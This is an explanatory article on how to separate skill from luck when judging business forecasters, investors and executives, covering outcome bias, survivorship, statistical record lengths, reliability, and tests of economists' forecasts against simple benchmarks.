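# Telling expert judgement from luck in business: forecasting records and executive decisions

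## Judgement, outcome and luck in business

Investors, boards and journalists judge people in business mostly by results, such as forecasts that came true, investments that paid off and companies that grew. Results come partly from judgement and partly from events that nobody foresaw or controlled. Since at least 1950, economists, psychologists and management researchers have tried to work out how much each contributes. The founding of Amazon illustrates the difficulty.

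In 1995 Jeff Bezos needed a million dollars to get Amazon going. He held 60 meetings with private investors, of whom 40 turned him down and about 20 put in roughly $50,000 each. Bezos told them there was a 70% chance they would lose their money, and he now thinks the risk was even higher, as Smith (2025) reports in *I had to take 60 meetings*. His parents invested $300,000, a large part of their savings, and by the end of the decade they were billionaires, according to the Academy of Achievement's *Jeffrey P. Bezos*. Fortune (2026) ranks Amazon first on its list of the 500 largest American companies.

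Whether the 20 judged well and the 40 badly depends on what they believed at the time and why. On the odds Bezos gave, the investment was worth making only if success would multiply the money more than 3.3 times (1 divided by 0.3), and everyone in those meetings had to guess that multiple for a kind of business that barely existed. An investor who thought an online bookshop might at best triple in value was right to decline, given that belief, however large Amazon later became. The belief may have been careless, but we would need to know what the investor had looked into at the time to tell.

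The success also doesn't settle whether 30% was the right figure, though it is weak evidence that the chance was higher. If Bezos's real chance was 60%, success was twice as likely as at 30%, so someone who began undecided between the two figures should now favour 60% by two to one.

### Good decisions and good outcomes

Decision analysts, who advise on choices under uncertainty, have long distinguished the quality of a decision from the quality of its outcome. A decision is good if the decider made sensible use of the odds and the stakes as they could be known at the time. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, separate the facts only the decider had, the facts the decider shares with whoever judges the decision later, and the facts only the later judge has. In the cases they consider, only the judge knows the outcome, so it cannot have been a reason for or against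 the choice.

An outcome can still be fair evidence about the quality of a decision. A judge who does not know what the decider knew may reasonably suspect that a disaster followed from bad thinking. The results of a run of similar decisions can also reveal odds that nobody knew beforehand. A shareholder who knows nothing about a chief executive except that three acquisitions in a row failed can fairly worry. The mistake, which Baron and Hershey called outcome bias, is to let the outcome affect one's assessment of a decision even when one already knows everything relevant that the decider knew.

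The researchers looked for outcome bias in five experiments. In the first, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). One decision concerned a bypass operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that kills 8% of patients. The students rated his physician's decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched pairs of cases, the gap averaged 0.70 points. The researchers asked the last eight students whether outcomes ought to count, and the seven who said no still showed the bias.

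Readers of medical stories may suspect that the doctor had information they were not given. So Baron and Hershey also gave 40 students a set of money gambles whose outcomes were determined by a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his choice of the gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Their ratings also depended on the outcome of the option he rejected, with refusing the gamble rated 15.1 if it would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

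Another experiment comes closer to what boards and investors do, because students had to make a prediction about the person. They forecast, on a scale of 0 to 100, how competent a physician would be at making decisions in future, knowing that someone else performed the operations. Among students who agreed that outcomes should not affect the forecast, good outcomes raised it by a small amount, 3.4 points on average.

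In the last experiment, 111 students said how willing they were to let a classmate choose card decks for them, when a red card paid each of them $20. In one version, the classmate drew first from a deck of unknown mix and then switched to an ordinary one. After two wins, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose and one became less willing. After two losses, three became more willing and 12 less willing. Yet the classmate who lost had chosen better, because a black card from the unknown deck is a reason to leave it and a red card is a reason to stay.

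These were small groups of students, but the effect has held up. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, gave the bypass story to 692 people online, each of whom read only one version. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death. That gap is about twice as large as the original one in standard deviations, perhaps because many of the Pennsylvania students, who saw both versions, remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. Neither study included a version without an outcome, so it is unclear whether success raises the rating or death lowers it. More awkwardly for the decision analysts, only 44 people in the new sample thought that outcomes should not count. Most people may not accept the principle to begin with. (The 44 still rated the decision higher after a success, by 1.71 to 0.96.)

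Aiyer and colleagues cite an experiment by König-Kersting and colleagues (2021) in which a financial agent's results changed people's trust in the agent, even though chance alone had determined those results. Managers also seem readier to blame luck for bad outcomes than to credit it for good ones, according to an exploratory survey, *The role of luck in the strategy-performance relationship*.

### The option nobody took

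A forecast is easier to judge than a decision because anyone can check it against the facts. Bezos in effect forecast a 70% chance of loss, and the loss did not happen. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not), averaged over all the questions. Lower scores are better. His forecast scores 0.7² = 0.49, worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50% every time. But if he had made the same forecast about many ventures and 70% of them had failed, his average would be 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, which is better than 0.25. Scoring a forecaster therefore requires many forecasts, but each one can eventually be checked.

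A company that chooses between options sees the result of only the one it chose. To judge whether it was right to buy a rival, one would need to know the profits it would have made without the purchase, which no accounts record. A bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) argued that this limits learning by trial and error. In a changing environment, a firm cannot compare the result of its action with the results of the alternatives, so it can learn at most whether the result was tolerable. He compared a firm, even in a stable environment, to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of its own rock but may never find the top of the mound.

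Shares on a stock exchange are a partial exception. An investor who passed one up can look up its price a year later, which is one reason investing is easier to study than management.

### Skill, luck and what to compare them with

Skill is the part of a person's results that would recur if that person made the same kind of judgement again with different chance events. Luck, or chance, is the part due to events the person neither foresaw nor controlled. Management scholars use "luck" more loosely. Liu and De Rond (2016), in *Good Night, and Good Luck*, found five senses of the word in the management literature, among them undeserved success and happy accident. They found the word in only 479 of 21,540 articles in six leading management journals.

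A track record is the full list of a person's past forecasts or decisions with their outcomes, including failures. Track records most often mislead because they leave out failures. Liu and De Rond note that people tend to study survivors and draw lessons from them. A benchmark is the result a judge must beat to show skill, and the choice of benchmark can determine whether the judge appears skilled.

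Suppose a product manager predicts whether each of 100 launches will succeed and gets 70 right. That is far better than the 50 or so a coin would get, but if only a third of launches succeed, predicting failure every time would get 67. Her score matches her colleagues' average and is a little below the 74 that a formula based on test sales and price might get. If she left, the person the company could hire in her place would get 62, so she is worth employing. The company would compare her with the formula to decide whether to automate the forecasts, and with the replacement to decide how hard to try to keep her.

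Researchers have talked past each other because they did not make this distinction. The psychologist Gary Klein studied how fire commanders make decisions, while Daniel Kahneman documented errors of judgement. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), they recognised that their two schools had measured expertise differently. Klein's school relied on the opinion of peers, who might say that a fire would not have spread so far if a different commander had been there. Kahneman's school preferred to compare professionals with a statistical formula that used the same information. Both schools could be right about the same people, because experienced clinicians can easily beat novices and still lose to the formula.

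Peers can also be easy to beat. Alchian observed that the fastest runner wins a race even if everybody loafs. Similarly, a company that leads an industry of weak competitors has shown only that it is better than they are.

### Why economists expected luck to matter

Alchian's larger argument was that markets keep the firms that make a profit, regardless of how they made it, and remove those that make losses. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving. An observer might call them wise and foresighted, though they were only lucky.

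Even a long run of success can be luck, as Alchian illustrated with an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair plays until the winner of the first toss is level with the other player again. Alchian wrote that a hundred-odd pairs would still be playing after ten years, and a dozen or so after a thousand years, if the players left the game to their heirs. The chance that a pair is still playing after n tosses is roughly 0.8/√n, so a hundred times as many tosses leaves a tenth as many pairs. Ten years is about 100 million tosses, which makes the chance about 0.00008, or 80 pairs in a million, so Alchian's figures are slightly high but about the right size.

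A firm's survival for a hundred years is not evidence of good management unless one knows how many firms started out and how large, risky and frequent their bets were. Alchian even suggested that there might be fewer old firms than chance alone would produce. He offered no data, and he said he was not denying that people in business plan and foresee, but he showed that survival alone cannot prove that they do. He also saw that success would affect reputations afterwards, so that people who break the rules "become" innovators if they prosper and reckless if they fail.

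Barney (1986), in *Strategic Factor Markets*, examines the role of luck in the markets where firms acquire whatever a strategy requires, such as other companies, skilled people or land. A firm might buy a rival for $100 million that turns out to be worth $130 million. If everyone had foreseen the true value, bidding would have pushed the price up to it and left no gain. Either the buyer had better expectations than the other bidders, or everybody expected $100 million and the buyer got lucky. The underlying point is that a firm must buy at least some inputs for less than they are worth, which Foss (2006), in *More on Strategic Factor Markets*, calls irritatingly obvious once one has read it.

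A firm that succeeds through better expectations looks the same from outside as one that succeeds through luck. Barney thought a firm was more likely to form better expectations from knowledge of its own abilities than from analysis of its market, since competitors can analyse the market too.

The argument has gaps. A warehouse beside a factory may be worth $130 million to the factory's owner and $100 million to everyone else, so the owner can buy it at a profit without private information or luck in the purchase. A later paper, *Strategic factor markets: Bargaining, scarcity, and resource complementarity*, makes this case more generally. Companies also need some things they cannot buy and must build themselves, such as a reputation for quality. Both objections allow for profit without luck or superior foresight, though either may explain how the factory came to be next to the warehouse.

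### Where experience produces skill

If chance can produce the record, it helps to know in which kinds of work skill could have developed. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decisions exists, but only under conditions one can specify. Kahneman and Klein, to their own surprise, agreed on the best-known statement of this view. They hold that skilled intuition is recognition, as when a nurse notices that an infant is falling ill in much the way that anyone notices that a friend is tired. It requires an environment regular enough to offer valid cues, and a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Poker is regular enough, because good play reliably improves the odds even though any hand may lose. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to skill, since people who have been lucky feel sure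 too.

Some business tasks meet these conditions. Kahneman and Klein draw on a 1992 review by James Shanteau, who found real expertise among accountants, grain inspectors and insurance analysts, and poor performance among stockbrokers and personnel selectors. Auditors appeared on both lists. They may do well with hard figures such as accounts receivable but much less well with signs of fraud. Picking shares is nearly hopeless, because if public information could predict a share's future, the price would already reflect it. The cues for approving personal loans are real but weak, and a formula does better than a loan officer, mostly because it weighs the cues the same way every time.

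Acquisitions and moves into new markets seem poorly suited to expert intuition, though Kahneman and Klein do not classify chief executives' large decisions. An executive makes few of them, and the results take years to arrive, by which time much else has changed. Kahneman and Klein do remark that many leaders celebrated in business books for trusting their gut owe their success more to luck than to genius.

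The conditions are an imperfect test, partly because it is hard to tell whether an environment is regular except by seeing whether anyone succeeds in it. Kahneman and Klein call long-range political forecasting impossible mainly because the experts whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock followed failed at it, but those experts could also have failed because they went about it badly. Good conditions also do not guarantee skill. Baseball scouts watch thousands of players and learn how they turn out, yet by the journalist Michael Lewis's account they gave too much weight to whether a young man looked like a ballplayer. Skill in one task also may not carry over to a related one. A financial analyst may judge very well whether a company will sell its products and have no skill in judging whether its shares are cheap.

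## How long a record must be to show skill

Even in work where people can acquire skill, a record shows skill only if it contains enough separate decisions. The number needed depends on how large the skill is compared with the effects of chance. It also depends on whether one chose the person before or after seeing the results, because the best record in a large group is usually partly due to luck.

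### Hits and misses

Suppose an executive gets 60% of her large decisions right and a coin toss would get 50%. After ten decisions she will have about six right. Someone tossing a coin gets six or more right 38% of the time, so ten decisions provide almost no evidence of her skill.

To work out how many would, one first has to choose how often to mistake a coin tosser for a skilled person (5% is customary) and how often to recognise someone who does have skill (80% is customary, and statisticians call this figure the power of the test). A formula then gives the number of decisions, N. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, from the handbook of the American standards agency, presents it as a way to check whether a factory's share of faulty products has changed. With the executive's numbers, it gives

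N = ((1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / 0.1)² ≈ 153.

The 0.1 is the gap between 60% and 50%. The square roots measure the chance variation at each hit rate, and 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the bell curve for the choices of 5% and 80%. Correcting for hits coming in whole numbers raises the answer to 163. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, halving the gap roughly quadruples the required record. A person who is right 55% of the time needs about 620 decisions, and one who is right 70% of the time needs about 37.

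An executive who makes four large decisions a year would take 38 years to reach 153. After five years she has made 20, and she must get 15 right to pass the test, because coin flips would produce 14 or more correct calls nearly 6% of the time. If her true success rate is 60%, she has a 13% chance of reaching 15, so failing the test on so short a record is very weak evidence that an executive lacks skill.

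The calculation also assumes that the decisions are independent, which they rarely are in one company. Twenty acquisitions made during the same boom may all look good until a recession hurts them all. If the outcomes of any two have a correlation of only 0.1, the 20 decisions carry about as much information as seven independent ones.

A harder benchmark also lengthens the record needed to show skill. The product manager who got 70 of 100 launches right would have got 67 right by always predicting failure. With 67% as a fixed standard, showing that someone who is right 70% of the time does better would take about 1,500 launches.

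At the other extreme, no test can tell whether a single success came from skill or luck. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) discusses a study by Gomez-Cram and colleagues (2026) that looked for skilled traders on prediction markets, where people bet on public events. The main analysis included only accounts that had traded in at least ten events. In a case study of bets about the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, the test classed three suspicious accounts as lucky winners. Those traders may well have known something, but one bet was too little evidence to show it.

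### Scoring probabilities

Counting hits wastes information, because it treats a 51% forecast and a 99% forecast as the same. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, calls it an extremely inefficient way to compare forecasters. The Brier score uses the whole probability. If an event's true probability is p and the forecaster says q, the expected score on that question is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

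If an event has probability p and a forecaster gives it probability q, the expected squared error is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². Even someone who knows the true probability can't avoid the first term, which is 0.25 for an even-odds event and 0.09 for one with a 10% chance. The second term is the penalty for being wrong about the probability, and an error of 10 percentage points adds only 0.01.

A penalty that small can take hundreds of questions to show. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, compares a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event with one whose probabilities are always off by 0.1. Suppose that every event has even odds. The perfect forecaster says 50% and scores exactly 0.25 each time. The other says 40% or 60%, and scores 0.16 when the error is towards the actual outcome and 0.36 when it is away from it, for an average of 0.26. Over 100 questions, the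 imperfect forecaster wins if more than 55 of the errors are towards the actual outcome, and ties if exactly 55 are. MacKay uses a bell-curve approximation to put the chance of winning at about 16%. The exact figure is 14%, with a further 5% chance of a tie. Over 400 questions, the chance of winning is still about 2%.

Skill is hardest to detect when events have even odds. If the true probabilities were all 10% or 90%, the imperfect forecaster would win a 100-question contest only about 5% of the time.

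Since nobody knows the true probabilities, in practice one has to compare forecasters with each other. MacKay's simple rule is that if two people's forecasts typically differ by δ, the gap between their average Brier scores over N questions has a standard deviation (its typical chance variation) of less than δ/√N. For forecasts that differ by 0.1 over 100 questions, this limit is 0.01, so a gap of more than 0.02 would be hard to attribute to luck. One would need 400 questions for a gap of 0.01 to be equally hard to attribute to luck.

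MacKay applied the rule to a forecasting tournament that his mathematics department at York ran for the 2010 football World Cup. He won by 0.002 over 64 matches, ahead of a runner-up who had copied the bookmakers' odds. In both tournaments that the department scored this way, less than 0.01 separated first place from third, and he concluded that the winner had probably been lucky each time.

These comparisons require everyone to answer the same questions. A weather forecaster who always gives the local frequency of rain scores 0.25 in a town where it rains every other day, and 0.09 in one where it rains every tenth day. Forecasts that give the true probabilities can therefore score near 0.25, which looks like guessing, as *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) shows by simulation. Forecasters who choose their own questions can also improve their scores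 without improving their judgement. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that someone with an average score of 0.16, for example, should skip every question with a true probability between 20% and 80%, even if he knows that probability exactly.

### Investment returns

Investors' results are amounts of money, so one compares the average excess return (the return minus the benchmark's) with how much the excess return varies from year to year. Suppose a fund beats its benchmark by an average of 2 percentage points a year, and the standard deviation of its yearly excess return is 4 points. Dividing 2 by 4 gives an information ratio of 0.5.

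The average over several years varies less than a single year does, by a factor of the square root of the number of years. The t-statistic, which measures how many standard deviations the average lies above zero, is therefore

t = information ratio × √years.

A fund with no skill has about a 1 in 44 chance of reaching t = 2. Since t is the annual ratio times the square root of the number of years, reaching 2 takes four years at a ratio of 1, 16 years at 0.5 and 100 years at 0.2. Using monthly returns does not shorten these times. The square root of the number of periods becomes √12 times larger, but the ratio becomes √12 times smaller, so t stays the same.

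After 16 years, a fund whose true ratio is 0.5 will have a t-statistic of 2 on average, so about half of such funds will still fall short of 2. It takes about 32 years for 80% of them to reach 2, which is longer than most careers in fund management.

All this assumes that returns roughly follow a bell curve. Some strategies make small, steady gains and occasionally lose a great deal, as an insurer of earthquake damage does. Suppose a manager collects $1 million a year for covering a disaster that has a 5% chance of happening each year and would cost $19 million net. The expected profit is zero, but the manager has a 60% chance of going ten years without a loss. The record would then show no variation, and therefore an infinite ratio of return to risk.

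Less extreme cases are less misleading. Bailey and López de Prado's *The Sharpe ratio efficient frontier* derives the length of record that an investor needs when returns do not follow a bell curve. It uses the Sharpe ratio, which is similar to the information ratio but measures returns against a safe asset. If the monthly ratio is 0.2 and returns follow a bell curve, about 70 months are enough to show at the 5% level that the true ratio is above zero. If large losses are much more common than large gains (a skewness of −2 and a kurtosis of 10, against 0 and 3 for the bell curve), the investor needs about 102 months.

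### How much of a lead to believe

A test only answers whether a person has any skill at all. Boards and investors usually need to know how much, and the raw record exaggerates it. Reliability, the share of the variation in measured performance that reflects lasting differences between people, gives the size of the correction:

reliability = skill variance / (skill variance + noise variance / years).

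Suppose fund managers' true skill has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points a year, and chance adds yearly noise with a standard deviation of 10. Squaring these gives variances of 4 and 100, so reliability over five years is 4 / (4 + 100/5), or one sixth. A manager who has beaten the average by 10 points a year over those five years is therefore likely to be about 1.7 points a year better than average. The other 8.3 points are probably luck.

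Over the next five years, the manager's results will, on average, be about 1.7 points above the rest, and observers may say that he lost his touch or grew complacent. Statisticians call this decline regression to the mean. It can happen without any change in the manager, because his earlier luck does not repeat. The record is still some evidence of skill, since there is about an 82% chance that he is better than average. But it would take 25 years of results for skill and luck to contribute equally to his lead.

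It is hard to know how much skill varies between people because nobody observes it directly. One way to estimate this is to see how well results in one period predict results in the next. If skill is stable and luck in each period is independent, the correlation between results in two separate five-year periods equals the reliability of a five-year record. This is why so much research on investors and executives tests whether performance persists.

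Skill may vary very little among people who have already passed a selection process. In the example, if the firm hires only managers from a narrow band and the spread of skill falls from 2 points to 1, reliability drops to about one in 21 and the 10-point lead implies an advantage of less than half a point in skill. The ranking is then nearly all luck, even if every manager is excellent. *A normative theory of luck* (2023) calls this the paradox of skill and traces it to a 1977 study of Wisconsin school superintendents by James C. March and James G. March, in which the chances of promotion or dismissal did not appear to vary between individuals. The study's title, *Almost Random Careers*, rather overstates the point, because a similar pattern would arise if the superintendents were all about equally good.

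Sport and games offer much longer records than business does, so they show what the correction looks like in real data. *Drafting for the Players* (2026) studied an online battle game in which players choose a character, or hero, and measured how much of a player's past edge with a hero carried over to the next game. The share was 24% for records of 30 to 59 games and 81% for records of 800 or more. The rule games / (games + 180) fits the pattern well, so a player needs 180 games before half of the edge carries over. Within a single period, half of the edge was reliable after only 74 games. The 180-game figure is higher because it accounts for changes over time as well as chance. A company changes at least as much over a decade as a video game does, so adding older results to an executive's record may do little good.

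Reliability also differs between tasks that look alike. *Putting Skill as Nearly Indistinguishable from Noise* (2025) found that a full season was enough to show significant skill in driving and approach shots for dozens of professional golfers, but in putting for only a handful. Putting skill varies so little between professionals that chance hides the differences.

A group of people can have skill even if their rankings are unreliable. Suppose that 300 analysts each have a true hit rate of exactly 60%. Together they would clearly beat a coin toss, yet the differences between their records would be entirely luck. *Reliability and statistical power* explains that a robust effect and a reliable ranking are separate matters. A company could learn from such a study that it should employ analysts, but not which ones to promote. It is also possible to see differences in skill where there are none,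 because chance differences between companies will make chief executives appear to matter in a statistical model even if they are all interchangeable.

### Picking the winner from a crowd

If 1,024 people each call ten coin tosses, one of them can be expected to get all ten right by chance. That perfect score would be strong evidence of unusual ability if the person had been picked beforehand, since any one person has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing all ten, but it is no evidence if the person was picked afterwards. Because of this multiple comparisons problem, a remarkable record means little until one knows how many people were trying.

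In business, the number of people trying is usually large and often unknown. Among 1,000 fund managers with no skill and the yearly noise of 10 points used above, about 13 would beat the average by 10 points or more a year over five years. One firm can produce the same effect by launching many funds and closing the ones that do badly.

When few managers are skilled, testing everybody at the 5% level can pick out more lucky managers than skilled ones. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 managers are skilled and that the test has 80% power. It will pick out 40 of the 50, along with about 48 of the 950 who have no skill. More than half of the apparently skilled managers are then false discoveries, people whom the test wrongly identifies as skilled. The share is higher when records are short. With the executive's 20 decisions and a pass mark of 15, the test picks out about six of the 50 skilled people and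 about 20 lucky ones, so about three quarters of its discoveries are false.

The usual response is to require stronger evidence for each person. To keep the chance of even one false discovery among 1,000 people at 5%, one can test each person at a level of 5% divided by 1,000. That requires a t-statistic of about 3.9, which a fund with an information ratio of 0.5 would take about 60 years to reach, instead of 16. The finance professor Campbell Harvey (2013) proposes reducing any reported Sharpe ratio by a "haircut" that grows with the number of strategies people tried. *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) corrects for the number of trials and for returns that aren't normally distributed. Both corrections need an accurate count of the trials, including unpublished ones. Researchers who study fund managers often use a bootstrap instead, which redraws the observed returns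 many times to simulate how good the luckiest of many unskilled managers would look.

Two remedies don't require a count of the competitors. One is to test the winner again, because a lucky caller has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting the next ten tosses right. The other is to use the corrected estimate instead of the raw record. If the assumed spread of skill is right, the estimate of 1.7 points already allows for the manager having come top of a large field.

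That second remedy fails when luck has heavy tails, meaning that extreme results are far more common than under a bell curve. Returns on start-ups are a likely example. Suppose that half of all firms have high skill, which adds 1 point to performance, and half have low skill, which adds 0. Luck adds or subtracts a random amount. The table shows the chance that a firm has high skill, given its result, when luck follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and when it follows a common heavy-tailed distribution (Student's t with one degree of freedom).

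| Result | Chance of high skill, bell-curve luck | Chance of high skill, heavy-tailed luck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 67% |
| 2 | 82% | 71% |
| 5 | 99% | 60% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 55% |

With bell-curve luck, a better result is always stronger evidence of skill, because a result of 10 is much less likely with a skill of 0 than with a skill of 1. With heavy-tailed luck, a result of 10 requires a freak event at either skill level, so the extra point of skill hardly matters. The chance of high skill peaks at a result of about 1.6, then falls back towards 50% as results get higher.

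In *When More Selection is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) examined whether survival indicates skill by simulating an industry of 50 firms in which the worst 10% close in each period and new ones replace them. When each firm drew its luck once, at its founding, and the luck followed a bell curve, the share of highly skilled firms rose steadily. When the luck had heavy tails, the share rose at first and then fell back towards 50%, and firms that had survived 100 periods were less likely to be highly skilled than firms that had survived 20.

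The result disappeared when the researchers drew new luck for every firm in every period. The share of skilled firms then kept rising even with heavy tails, because each period was a separate test. A company that has prospered for 50 years on one early patent has in effect passed only one test. The simulation thus adds a condition to Alchian's argument about survival. Old firms may be worth imitating if their luck could have turned many times, but much less so if an early windfall has protected them ever since.

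### Whether the top performer is the best

Success often makes further success more likely. A popular product attracts customers because it is popular, and a manager with one good year gets a bigger budget for the next. *A normative theory of luck* describes a model, published by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu in 2012, in which the strength of this effect varies between people much more than merit does, and observers cannot tell how strong it is for any one person. In the model, an extreme result is mainly a sign that the effect was strong, so it is weak evidence of merit. People just below the top tend to have more merit and better prospects than those at the top.

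Liu's study of 8,297 acts on the American singles chart between 1980 and 2008 fits the prediction. Acts that had peaked between 22nd and 30th place did best with their next single, while those that had reached the top 20 saw their next single peak at about 40th to 45th on average. The chart does not measure talent, however, and a hit may itself affect the next single, for instance if the record label rushes it out. Similarly, a 2023 study by Keuschnigg and colleagues found that the very highest earners had lower average cognitive ability than people who earned somewhat less, though cognitive ability is only one of the things that might merit a high salary.

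The model depends on observers not knowing how strongly success feeds on itself. In their later paper *When Reinforcing Processes Generate an Outcome-Quality Dip*, Denrell and Liu accept that it would not apply to an industry where everyone knows that the effect is strong. In such an industry, they find that the dip in quality comes in the middle. A product that got lucky early but reached only a moderate market share has probably failed to build on that luck, so it may be worse than a less popular product that had no early luck. Products with the highest shares are the best on average. Among action and adventure films, average audience ratings first rose with ticket sales, then fell, then rose again. Dramas, which open in fewer cinemas and depend less on early momentum, showed no such dip. So the finding that top performers are worse than those just below them does not hold for every kind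 of self-reinforcing success.

An experiment by Matthew Salganik and colleagues (2006), which Denrell and Liu discuss, comes close to replaying history. The researchers divided visitors to a website into eight groups. Visitors could listen to and download the same 48 songs, but could see only their own group's choices. One song that independent listeners had rated as middling took an early lead in one group and became the most popular there. In business, observers can see only one group, and if it had been this one, they would have considered the song a hit.

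If early success makes later success easier, a second success is also weaker evidence of skill than it seems. Denrell, Liu and Maslach (2022), in *Underdogs and One-hit Wonders*, argue that a person who fails and then succeeds can be more impressive than one who succeeds twice. Suppose that strong founders have a 60% chance of succeeding the first time and weak ones 40%. After a success, investors are generous, and the chances rise to 80% and 60%. After a failure, money is scarce, and they fall to 40% and 10%. If strong and weak founders are equally common, a founder with two successes has a 67% chance of being strong, and one who failed and then succeeded has a 73% chance. This result requires early failure to hurt weak founders much more than strong ones, which may not be true in every industry.

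Risk-taking can put a firm with worse average results in first place even without such feedback. James G. March showed in 1991 that as the number of competitors grows, finishing first depends more on the variability of a firm's results and less on their average. If the results of 100 cautious firms average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and those of 100 bold firms average 0 with a standard deviation of 2, the best cautious firm will typically finish at about 3.5 and the best bold firm at about 5.

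Aldous simulated forecasting tournaments with 100 questions, whose true probabilities ran from 5% to 95%. When two forecasters competed, one whose probabilities were typically off by 0.10 beat one who was off by 0.15 in 78% of tournaments, and beat one who was off by 0.20 in 92%. When 300 contestants competed at once, with typical errors spread evenly from 0 to 0.3, the winner was most often somewhere around the 100th most accurate, and the most accurate contestants never won.

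This happens because the best forecasters all give nearly the same forecasts and so get nearly the same score, as if they were a single contestant. The less accurate ones err in different directions, and a few happen to err towards what actually occurs. If every event had even odds, a perfect forecaster would finish with a total of exactly 25 (lower is better). Contestants who always said 30% or 70% would average 29, with a standard deviation of 1.83. In a large enough field, one or two of them would get lucky by three standard deviations and finish at around 23 or 24.

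The effect weakens when nobody is close to perfect. When Aldous raised everybody's error, the more accurate contestants won more often, although less often than one might expect. He considers the assumption that contestants make independent errors the more serious weakness of his model. Real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction, so fewer of them land near the truth by luck.

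Aldous thought his results cast some doubt on how Tetlock and his colleagues chose their "superforecasters", the top performers in a year of forecasting tournaments. But the researchers had put these people into elite teams, which stayed highly accurate for two years in a row across hundreds of questions instead of falling back towards the average. A group chosen mostly by luck would not have done that, though teamwork may account for some of the accuracy.

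## Economists' forecasts against simple benchmarks

Professional economists are among the easiest people in business to score. Banks, consultancies and large companies publish forecasts of growth, inflation or unemployment every month or quarter, and a government agency later publishes the actual figure. Forecasters in a survey all answer the same questions, and some surveys go back decades. Researchers have searched these long records, which executives lack, for individuals who are reliably better than the rest.

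### Beating a formula and beating the average

The most thorough search for superior forecasters is *Do Any Economists Have Superior Forecasting Skills?* (Qu, Timmermann and Zhu, 2020). It uses Bloomberg's survey of economists, taking forecasts of 14 American economic figures, including job growth, unemployment, inflation, GDP, home sales and the Federal Reserve's interest rate. The series start between 1997 and 2010 and end in 2019. The researchers treated each firm as one forecaster and kept only forecasts made seven to ten days before the official release.

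They scored each forecast by its squared error and compared it with two benchmarks. The easier one was an autoregressive model, a formula that predicts the next figure from the last one alone:

next figure = a + b × last figure,

with a and b re-estimated as new data arrive. The harder one was the simple average of all the forecasts in the survey that month. Anyone can look up the average, so a client has little reason to rely on a single economist who cannot beat it.

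For job growth, 97 of 153 firms were significantly more accurate than the formula and one was significantly less accurate. This is only modest evidence of judgement, because the formula used only the previous figure, while the economists had weeks of other news. Compared with the average, four firms were significantly more accurate and 58 were significantly less accurate.

The 11 series with monthly figures give 1,001 pairs of a firm and a series. Firms did significantly better than the average in 20 of them and significantly worse in 330. If every firm had been exactly as good as the average, luck alone would have produced about 50 significant wins, so even the 20 wins may have been luck.

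Qu and his co-authors used a "Sup" test, short for supremum, the highest value in a set. They gave each of the 1,001 pairs a score much like a t-statistic, then used a bootstrap to estimate how high the best score would get by luck. They cut the record into blocks of months, multiplied every firm's results in a block by the same random number, which was as likely to be negative as positive, and noted the highest score that resulted. Using the same number for all firms preserved the tendency of economists to be wrong together. After many repetitions, they counted a firm as better than the benchmark only if its real score was higher than 90% of these simulated maximums.

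By this test, 49 firms beat the formula on at least one series, and no firm was significantly worse than it. Only the Canada Pension Plan Investment Board beat the average, on job growth, and it had submitted forecasts only during 2005. When the researchers required at least 25 forecasts from each firm, 49 firms still beat the formula but none beat the average. Cases in which a firm was significantly worse than the average rose from six to 11.

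The researchers also looked for narrower kinds of skill. They found no specialist who beat the average on inflation, housing, growth, the labour market or interest rates, and no generalist who beat it across all the monthly series together. When they took each calendar year separately and corrected for the number of years, two firms stood out, Commerzbank in 2018 and JP Morgan in 2019. Nobody stood out in 2008, when one might have expected the best economists to distinguish themselves. (These forecasts came days before each release, so they show how well economists followed the financial crisis as it happened, and say nothing about who foresaw it.)

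A test this strict will also miss real skill, as the corrected test for 1,000 fund managers would. Some firms in the survey may well be slightly better than the average, but a client could not tell which ones from these records.

### Why the average is hard to beat

Suppose that two economists predict growth of 2% and 4%, and growth turns out to be 3.4%. Their squared errors are 1.96 and 0.36, which average 1.16. The average of the two forecasts is 3%, with a squared error of only 0.16. This always works the same way:

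squared error of the average forecast = average squared error − spread of the forecasts.

The spread is the average squared distance of the forecasts from their mean, which is 1 here. Whenever economists disagree, their average forecast has a smaller squared error than the individual forecasts do on average, because some of the individual errors cancel out.

Averaging forecasts helps only a little when economists make the same mistakes. If all forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.8, the average forecast of a large group has a squared error 20% below each member's. In the Bloomberg data, the firms' squared error was typically 10% to 30% higher than that of the average forecast. A firm therefore needed a squared error about 9% to 23% lower than its peers' to match the average.

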